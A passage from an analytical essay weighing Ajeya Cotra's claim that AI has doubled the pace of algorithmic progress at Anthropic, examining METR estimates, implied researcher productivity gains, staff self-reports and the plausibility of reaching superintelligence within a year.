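The rest of Cotra's verdict depends on the cause of the acceleration, because Anthropic's policy also requires twice the pace expected without significant help from AI. If METR's 80 per cent is right, that pace is 118 in the earlier example. The current pace of 190 is 1.6 times as high, short of the 236 needed for a doubling. The ratio would be higher if progress would have slowed without AI, but nobody can observe that. Cotra's verdict is therefore premature as a claim about measured progress. It is easier to defend under the policy's words "or expect", since Anthropic had told investors shortly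 before that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra's extrapolation relies much more heavily on the cause of the acceleration. She estimates that AI must now be making researchers about ten times as productive to sustain a doubled pace, but this holds only if other inputs have not accelerated. In her model, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour, but only three times the labour if research compute also triples.

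Cotra notes that her figure fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelve times, but this match adds little support. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research had already asked exactly what question staff were given in an earlier survey and how long they spent answering it. People who feel twelve times as fast may be thinking mainly of the tasks where AI helps most.

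To get from there to superintelligence within a year, the loop has to resemble the first row of the table above. The trend does not show this, and Cotra's own reasoning gives some reason to doubt it. On her figures, AI's help had to keep rising just to hold the pace constant, so it would have to rise even faster for progress to accelerate again. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.
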